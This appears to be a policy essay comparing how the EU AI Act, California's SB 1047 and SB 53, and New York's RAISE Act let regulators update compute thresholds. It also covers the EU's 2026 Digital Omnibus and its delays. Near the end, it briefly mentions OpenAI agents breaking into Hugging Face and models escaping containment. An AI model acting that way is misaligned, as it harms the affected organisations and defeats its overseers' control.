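Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold "when necessary", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A delegated act, roughly the EU's equivalent of British regulations, lets the Commission change a non-essential part of a law without reopening the rest. This power also covers the benchmarks and indicators that the Commission uses to judge a model's capabilities, so it could add test scores to the compute figure. It does not cover the duties on developers.

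Article 97 sets out the steps. The Commission consults experts from each member state and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. It then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can veto the act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, but neither can amend it. A veto in Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not only of those who vote. If both say early that they have no objection, the act can take effect sooner.

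This is slower than the four to six weeks that British regulations normally spend in Parliament, and not much faster than a short British bill. It is still quick enough to be useful. If the Commission had adopted a new threshold in September 2025, the threshold would have taken effect by March 2026 at the latest, five months before the Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

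The Commission's power under Article 97 lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. EU lawmakers did much more to prevent the Commission from misusing the power than to ensure that it would use it.

### Seventeen months of requests

In July 2025 the independent experts who had led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice for the riskiest models, warned that the compute threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. They wrote that the Commission had several tools to deal with this and "needs to use them". It could change the threshold, let companies contest their classification quickly, look at measures other than compute, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models.

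Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that month that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September and preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider plan to simplify EU digital law. In October the study for the Joint Research Centre recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$.

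LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from early February that included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models were at the top of the list. The Commission gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which presumably guide its decisions on dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission could rank these tasks as it liked because, as LexisNexis explains, it chooses when to adopt a delegated act if the law sets no date.

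By 9 April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi. Enforcement began on 2 August with the old threshold in place. In mid-November Holistic AI, which checks its copy of Article 51 against the official text, still described the article as unchanged since its adoption. That copy would not show a delegated act still in its veto period, but the Commission does not appear to have announced one. The Commission's panel of independent scientific experts met on 23 November to plan its first work, on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among them.

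If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 January 2027, the change would normally take effect in April, or in July if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. By then 21 to 24 months would have passed since the drafters' warning, longer than the year and a half that an early law could tolerate in the illustrative calculation. But that calculation assumed the rule was useless, and the EU's threshold still covers every developer near the frontier. The delay has probably wasted some of the companies' and the regulator's effort but done the public little harm.

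### Why the threshold stayed where it was

The Commission has said little in public about why it has not acted. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of how well rules can adapt while staying predictable for companies. Doing both is difficult, but a company above $10^{25}$ FLOP would be unlikely to object to an unexpected increase in the threshold.

Lack of staff is a better explanation. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to start, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had wanted 100 in the Office's safety unit. They praised the existing staff but said that urgent deadlines took up their time and that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office.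 An office this busy with urgent deadlines will put off any task that has none. Putting off updates also adds to its work, since an outdated threshold gives the same few officials more models to examine.

The Commission also had a less conspicuous way to relieve companies. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the Commission's guidelines let developers use evidence of a model's capabilities when they contest its classification. This allows some adaptation without a delegated act, but it works one model at a time and takes up staff time. The Commission may also have had a political reason not to release some models from the heavier duties, since doing so would have looked bad in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

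Whatever the reason, this case counts against part of the earlier argument about lock-in, which held that ministers would probably repair an overly burdensome rule quickly because the companies paying for it would complain. The Commission heard complaints from companies' home governments and independent experts, but it did not change the number.

### The amending law of 2026

The EU did change the AI Act in other ways. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, though Parliament's research service dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May. It came into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

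The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI mainly postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus came into force, but companies now have until 2 December 2027. They have until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

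The EU had left much of the technical detail of these duties to European standards bodies, which missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the delay to the rules was "not about backing down" but about having standards and guidelines ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. This matters for supporters of an early British law, because their plan also leaves the detail to a document that somebody else has to write on time.

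An optimist can point out that 27 governments and a parliament changed a major law in just over eight months, within the five to ten months that a British bill might take. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls "postponement" an incomplete description of the change, because the new law also strengthened enforcement, for instance by letting the AI Office carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties.

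From 2 December 2026, the law also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable result and its safeguards are inadequate. The ban began to apply eleven months after the Grok scandal, while British ministers had not yet used their own new power by mid-October.

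The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that they only gave the EU more time. She thinks that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus did not fix these problems.

Her complaint is about burdens, so it doesn't show that the Act had gone out of date. But she is right that postponing a duty is different from improving it. Delay is probably the easiest amendment to agree on, because companies welcome it and nobody has to decide what a better rule would be.

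The timing also made the Omnibus easier than most amendments. The Commission noted in its proposal that the high-risk duties had not yet started to apply. No court had interpreted them, and most companies had probably not finished preparing for them. Lock-in was supposed to come from the habits and investments that companies build up under a law, so the Omnibus is weak evidence of how hard it would be to change duties they had followed for years. The duties on the largest general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them unchanged. Believers in lock-in would expect that, but the Commission had already said it preferred to deal with the threshold separately.

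Lawmakers also rejected a more flexible start date for the high-risk duties. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, with dates in 2027 and 2028 as the final deadlines. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed, which let companies plan for them but meant that the duties would not start earlier if the standards were ready early.

### Three American update clauses

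California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the strongest update clause of the American bills. It would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations resetting the compute threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations, but the legislature would not have voted on them. If the agency missed the first date, the original threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have stayed in force until it acted.

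However, the agency could have changed only the compute figures. The bill also covered only models that cost more than \$100 million to train, and the agency could not have lowered that amount. Updating the compute figures therefore could not have brought in the cheaper, specialised models that worried Newsom. This made his objection that the bill would miss those models stronger than his general objection about adaptability.

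SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is less adaptable because any change to its definitions needs a new bill. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply to it. These reviews cover more than SB 1047's would have, because they include the \$500 million revenue test as well as the compute threshold.

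If the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and lawmakers passed it during the year, it would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028. If training compute for the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year, a threshold meant to follow the frontier would be about five times too low when it took effect, unless lawmakers had allowed for the growth. This delay would matter less for SB 53 than for a stricter law, because most of SB 53's duties concern publishing and reporting.

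New York's RAISE Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will report every year and can make rules to carry out the law. An office with that power normally cannot change a number set in the statute, so a new threshold would probably need a vote by the legislature. The legislature has already amended the law quickly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, who passed them in early 2026. But like the EU's postponement, this happened before the duties applied to anyone.

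| Law | Who can change the threshold | When | Does the legislature have to vote? | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | "When necessary" | No, but Parliament or the Council can veto | Apparently unused |
| California's SB 1047 | State agency, with a board's approval | Every year from 2027 | No | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, on a department's recommendation | Recommendations every year from 2027 | Yes | First recommendation due by 1 January 2027 |
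| New York's RAISE Act | Probably only the legislature | No fixed date | Probably | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Only the EU's power has existed long enough for anyone to judge whether it gets used. If SB 1047 had become law, its first update would be due next month.

### What gets a power used

The European record suggests that a deadline does more than a wide power to get rules updated in time. The Commission could have changed the threshold at any time and didn't. It proposed the Omnibus less than nine months before the high-risk duties were due to start. Parliament and the Council approved the Omnibus in June 2026, and it came into force six days before that start date. The code of practice also had a deadline, which the AI Act set at 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it ten weeks late, on 10 July.

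A deadline does not guarantee action, as the missing standards show. The Commission also missed a December 2013 deadline for a delegated act setting criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. Sweden could at least point to a missed deadline in court. A similar case over the AI threshold would be hard to bring, because the Commission can reply that a change is not yet "necessary".

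Deadlines seem to work best when missing them hurts the people who have to act. If the Omnibus had failed, thousands of companies would have had to follow rules without the standards that explained them, and would have blamed Brussels. Leaving the threshold at $10^{25}$ had no such consequence on any particular day.

A body of experts whose job is to raise the problem would also help if it existed early enough. The EU's scientific panel has 60 members and may advise on how to classify models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, but the Commission appointed it only in June 2026. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel helped on another matter by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models had escaped containment. The Office, which did not need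 new legislation to make these requests, asked about every such case, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

Britain might do better here. The code's drafters cited its AI Security Institute as the model for recruiting technical staff because it paid well above normal government rates and approached leading researchers directly. They noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The institute has more than a hundred technical experts, so it could report each year on a compute threshold without much trouble.

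The effect of political pressure is harder to judge. Almost all the reported pressure on the EU's threshold was to raise it, but the pressure did not succeed. Businesses also pushed mainly to loosen the high-risk duties, and in that case there was a deadline. The ban on sexual images is the main case of tightening, and it followed a public scandal. Officials have not yet used an update power in any of the four laws to bring more frontier models under a rule. Companies would fight that change hardest, and it is the change that would matter most if efficient small models became dangerous.

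The model clause would have handled the EU's situation somewhat better. If the Institute had reported in July 2025 that the threshold no longer fitted, the Secretary of State would have had until October to propose a new one or explain to Parliament why not. A minister who preferred the old number could still have written a bland explanation each year. Under a stronger version, the Institute's recommended threshold would take effect after three months unless the minister or either House stopped it. The House of Lords would very probably object that this lets an unelected body decide which companies a law covers.
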